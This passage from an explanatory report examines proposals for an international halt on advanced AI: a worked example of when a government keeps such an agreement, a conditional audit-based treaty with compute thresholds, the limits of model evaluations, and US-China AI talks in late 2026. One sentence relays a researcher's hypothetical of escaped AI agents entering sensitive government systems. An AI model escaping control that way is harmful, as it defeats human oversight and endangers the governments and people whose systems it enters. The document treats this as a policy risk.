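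If each project has a 10% chance of causing extinction, racing alone is worth 0.9 minus 1, or –0.1, so a founder that trusts its rival prefers the halt. But if the rival is secretly racing, keeping the agreement is worth –5.5 and joining the race about –3.5. The founder's choice therefore depends on how sure it is that the rival is complying:

| Chance that one project causes extinction | When the founder keeps the agreement |
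|---|---|
| 5% | Never |
| 10% | When it is at least 95% sure of its rival |
| 20% | When it is at least 48% sure |

These values are invented, and a government that considered extinction worse would need less assurance. But they suggest that a stronger belief in the danger can make up for weaker inspections. Many experts put the risk at around 10%, according to Scher and his colleagues. In this example, a government that accepted that estimate would want near certainty that its rival was complying, and a veto over inspections would make that hard to get.

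### Stopping only if tests find a danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less demanding, conditional treaty that would let development continue by default. Developers that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

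Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for such thresholds vary ten-thousandfold, from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act uses the highest of these figures. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

Like the companies' Seoul commitments, a conditional treaty would require little sacrifice until a model failed its tests, so it should attract more members than MIRI's treaty. But if the institutes ordered a pause, a member would have to stop its most valuable project because of a disputed test.

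The tests are not good enough to settle such a dispute. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and Britain's AI institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The paper discusses the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI's help. Such trials could be slow, and a developer might finish another model in the meantime.

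MIRI's team would avoid the dispute by setting a low limit in advance, even though it would ban many harmless models. That is safer if the limit holds, but governments would have to give up those models before anyone has shown them to be dangerous. The conditional treaty looks much easier to join, but also easier to abandon when it matters. It could still be a useful first step because inspectors would gain experience and governments would learn whether they could trust one another's audits.

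The paper lists safety institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A network limited to these would leave out China, so Chinese developers would have no reason to obey its orders.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026 while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The quoted passages do not mention limiting development, and they are nearly identical except that the American one has "super intelligence"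 where the Chinese one has "AI".

The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). An investor told AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's value will depend on details such as who answers and what counts as an incident. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers what would happen if escaped AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems. It is unclear how either government could then assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

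Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry reported only a general aim of keeping AI under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi had agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more military operations, but nobody has published rules for it or a way to check compliance.

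On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for him, but reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

### Why neither founder is ready to halt

The American government treats safety talks as separate from the race. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said, arguing that keeping American laboratories at the frontier is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He is open to moderate safety rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States would give up its lead, which MIRI's team lists as a drawback.

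Xi has emphasized control more than Trump has. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Xi told Trump their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. That falls well short of agreeing to slow down. China's state press dismissed Amodei's plan as a club with its rules already written. After the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in mid-November on protecting AI supply chains, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

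A halt would have serious drawbacks for China too. China would gain an equal vote and stop the American lead from growing, but the draft restricts research into making better AI chips. Chinese chip companies might therefore have to stop improving their products while still behind Nvidia. China would then depend on foreign suppliers for as long as the halt lasted.

China's own proposals for governing AI offer technology and a voice to countries that have little of either. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The resolution is not binding and does not call for its supporters to limit anything. Roytburg reports that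 Beijing is also trying to win over other countries with open-source AI. That attracts partners, but no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Relations between the United States and China had worsened by early December. On 30 November the US government warned American companies of growing risks in China, and the next day Beijing accused it of "malicious smearing". Beijing had already described the new American limits on renting chips abroad as economic coercion, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. On 4 December the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using AI to break into the networks of several government agencies, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing denies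 such allegations.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A working alert channel is a more realistic goal, and it would fit the early part of MIRI's plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and leaves the halt until later.
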